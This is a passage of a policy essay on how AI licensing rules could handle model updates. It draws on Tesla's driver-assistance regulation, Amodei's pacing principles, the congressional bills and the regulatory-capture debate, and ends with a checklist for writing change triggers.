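The rules for driver-assistance software often depend on how much of the driving the maker intends it to do. The usual scale, from the engineering association SAE International's standard J3016, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, it does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, it does the same without needing a person to take over.

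J3016 assigns the level by the maker's design intent. According to the standard, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level partly describes the role that the maker gives the driver. This approach sensibly keeps a prototype robotaxi with an employee at the wheel at Level 4, because its maker is building it to drive alone. It also keeps a Level 2 car from being classed as Level 4 just because it stays on the road while its driver is asleep.

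But it also lets the maker choose which rules apply. In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, Tesla described its software for city streets as Level 2 and said the final release would also be Level 2. California required testing permits and reports only from Level 3 upwards, so Tesla's customers could try unfinished software on public roads without permits or reports. Later updates let the cars handle much more of the driving, but the software stayed at Level 2 because Tesla still told drivers to pay attention. In June 2025 Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, with nobody in the driver's seat, using a version of the same software.

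California eventually acted against the product's name rather than its automation level. In December 2025 the department ruled that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In February 2026 it decided not to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars, because the company had changed its marketing.

Federal regulators look at what the cars do. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose software let them roll slowly through stop signs, and fixed them with an update that turned the feature off. In October 2025 the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. The Level 2 label did not protect Tesla from the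 recall or the investigation, but both came after the cars were on public roads.

### The same update under each rule

Suppose a provider fine-tunes its own hosted model, the one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, to be more helpful to programmers. The fine-tuning uses 10^22 operations and, as a side effect, raises the share of dangerous hacking requests the model complies with from 5% to 40%. The table applies each regulator's method to this update as if every regulator covered the model.

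| Method | Question for the provider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change plan | Did the plan include this training, and did the new version pass the planned tests? | Blocked, if the tests include dangerous requests |
| Substantial modification | Did an unplanned change affect compliance with the requirements? | New assessment, if the provider notices |
| One-third test | Did somebody else use more than a third of the original compute? | No new duties |
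| Update process | Did the update affect anything that the regulator approved? | Back to the regulator, if the approval covered refusals |
| Declared design | Has the provider changed what it says the model is for? | No change |

The methods that can catch the update work only if somebody tests for the side effect. The one-third test and the declared design miss the side effect, however obvious it is. A developer can cause such a side effect without any bad intent, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

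### Checkpoint, model family or developer

A licence for frontier models could attach to a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved at one moment. This is the most precise choice, and an inspector could confirm that the approved file is the one in use. But the system's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards, which can all change while the file stays the same.

Licensing every checkpoint is also slow. If a provider finishes a new version every two weeks and each review takes four weeks, users always get versions at least four weeks old, and a fix for a new jailbreak may have to wait in the same queue. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

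A licence for a *model family* would cover every version that comes from the same original training run. This would avoid a lot of repeated testing, because the versions share most of their knowledge, but it would also hide large differences between them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from one model, yet only one of them was safe to offer to the general public. Later training can also make a version much more capable, so a family licence needs to limit how far a version can differ from the one the regulator tested.

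If the licence attaches to the developer, as in the entity-based proposals discussed earlier, it covers every update automatically. The regulator can supervise the developer's update process, much as under Regulation 156. But if one product turns out to be dangerous, a regulator would hesitate to revoke the licence, because that would also shut down the company's harmless products.

For hosted models, it would probably be best to license the developer's update process, require each model family to have a tested baseline and a plan for routine changes, and review an individual checkpoint only if it sets off a change trigger.

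### Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for a federal law on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping AI development but wants to slow it enough to manage the risks. His principles apply to different things. The details in the table come from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

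| Principle | Attaches to | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and disclosure of serious incidents | Model | When training or internal use of a new frontier model begins |
| Mandatory outside testing, with government power to block | Model | Before release, and for internal training and use |
| Evaluators inside the company with roughly an employee's access | Developer | All the time |
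| Waiting period before a model can help to improve later ones | Model | When its capabilities are "significantly greater" |
| Limits on the pace of progress | Whole industry | All the time |

The waiting period comes closest to a behaviour-based trigger, because it depends on how capable the model is and not on how much training it took. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. A law would still have to define "significantly greater" and specify which earlier model to compare against.

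That choice could decide how much the waiting period achieves. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate comes from his group's own forecasting model, has wide uncertainty, and assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If the wait applied only to major releases, developers could use each minor version immediately, and the delay would presumably be shorter.

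Anthropic has begun a voluntary version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research on its successors. It also put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These delays put Anthropic at a real disadvantage in a close race, but it decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

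Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined administrative process in using any power to block models, so that its decisions aren't arbitrary or secretive. His company's experience with Fable 5 is a good argument for that. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements.

Amodei also argues that following the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that approach, if an update fell just short of the trigger and caused harm, a court could still ask whether the company had taken reasonable care.

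*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills now before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act is the closest to a conventional licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3, in a press release that Targeted News Service republished.
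- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Its sponsors released an outline in November, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the bill is still a discussion draft.
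- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The original July version scaled its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A limit on the growth of capabilities could catch a long series of small updates that a release-by-release licence would let through. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, so until then the government could stop a dangerous update but would have no routine way to find one.

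### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the same costs would be impossible for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

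The strength of this argument depends on what must be licensed. Suppose an assessment costs $2 million, an invented figure. If every version needed its own licence, a large lab that releases four models a year would pay $8 million, while a software company that fine-tunes 300 small models for its clients would pay $600 million. If the law covered only frontier developers, the software company would pay nothing.

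Amodei's principles are about frontier models and companies, so they would not cover most of the businesses Sacks is worried about, but a careless definition could include them. If a company fine-tunes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the resulting model has slightly more total training compute than the original, so a threshold based on total compute would treat the company's small modification as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks accepted, even while attacking the draft bill mentioned earlier, that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies."

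The EU's one-third test solves this problem for small companies, but only because it doesn't measure what their modifications do. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise. A cheap behaviour test would be a better compromise. The regulator could publish a standard set of dangerous requests for modifiers to run automatically on their models, and require a full assessment only if the results were much worse than the original model's.

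The charge of regulatory capture is weaker when applied to competition among the leading labs. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of the leader's advantage.

Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after Amodei's first essay in September. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is still a good reason to have someone else write the thresholds.

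### A checklist for writing a change trigger

The figures in this list are examples, and a regulator would need to adjust them.

1. Compare each update with the last version that the regulator assessed. This prevents the ratchet described earlier for open models. If a rise of more than 5 points triggers a new assessment and every update adds 2, the third update needs one.
2. List everything that counts as a change. The list should cover the whole current configuration, not only the weights, and the amount of computing work allowed per request.
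3. Test behaviour after every update, with the safeguards on and off. Set a separate limit for each kind of danger, because an average can hide a model that has become safer about chemistry and much worse about hacking.
4. Use enough test questions to detect the change. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, the 9-point uncertainty in the earlier comparison of open models would shrink to about 3 points. A 5-point trigger needs something closer to the larger number.
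5. Keep a limit on size as well, to catch effects that nobody thought to test for. It should add up all the training since the last assessment. With a limit of 1% of the original compute, the model in the earlier example would need a new assessment after thirty fine-tunes of 10^22 operations.
6. Name the changes that always need a new assessment, whatever the tests show. Publishing the weights, starting to sell fine-tuning and removing a safeguard that the licence relied on all belong here, and so does letting the model take serious actions without a person's approval.
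7. Let the company get routine changes approved in advance, with pass marks that it can't alter after seeing the results.
8. Specify who has to run the tests. The provider should test its own updates, and a business that modifies someone else's model should run the regulator's standard set. People who alter downloaded weights in private won't do either, so their changes have to be part of the assessment before release.
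9. Set deadlines for both sides. A company should be able to send out an urgent safety fix at once and report it within, say, three days. For other updates that set off the trigger, the old version should keep its licence during the review unless it is dangerous too.
10. Give every version a number that customers can see, and audit a random sample of the updates that the company decided were too minor to report. If the auditor finds one that should have gone to the regulator, the company should lose the right to classify its own updates until it has fixed its process.
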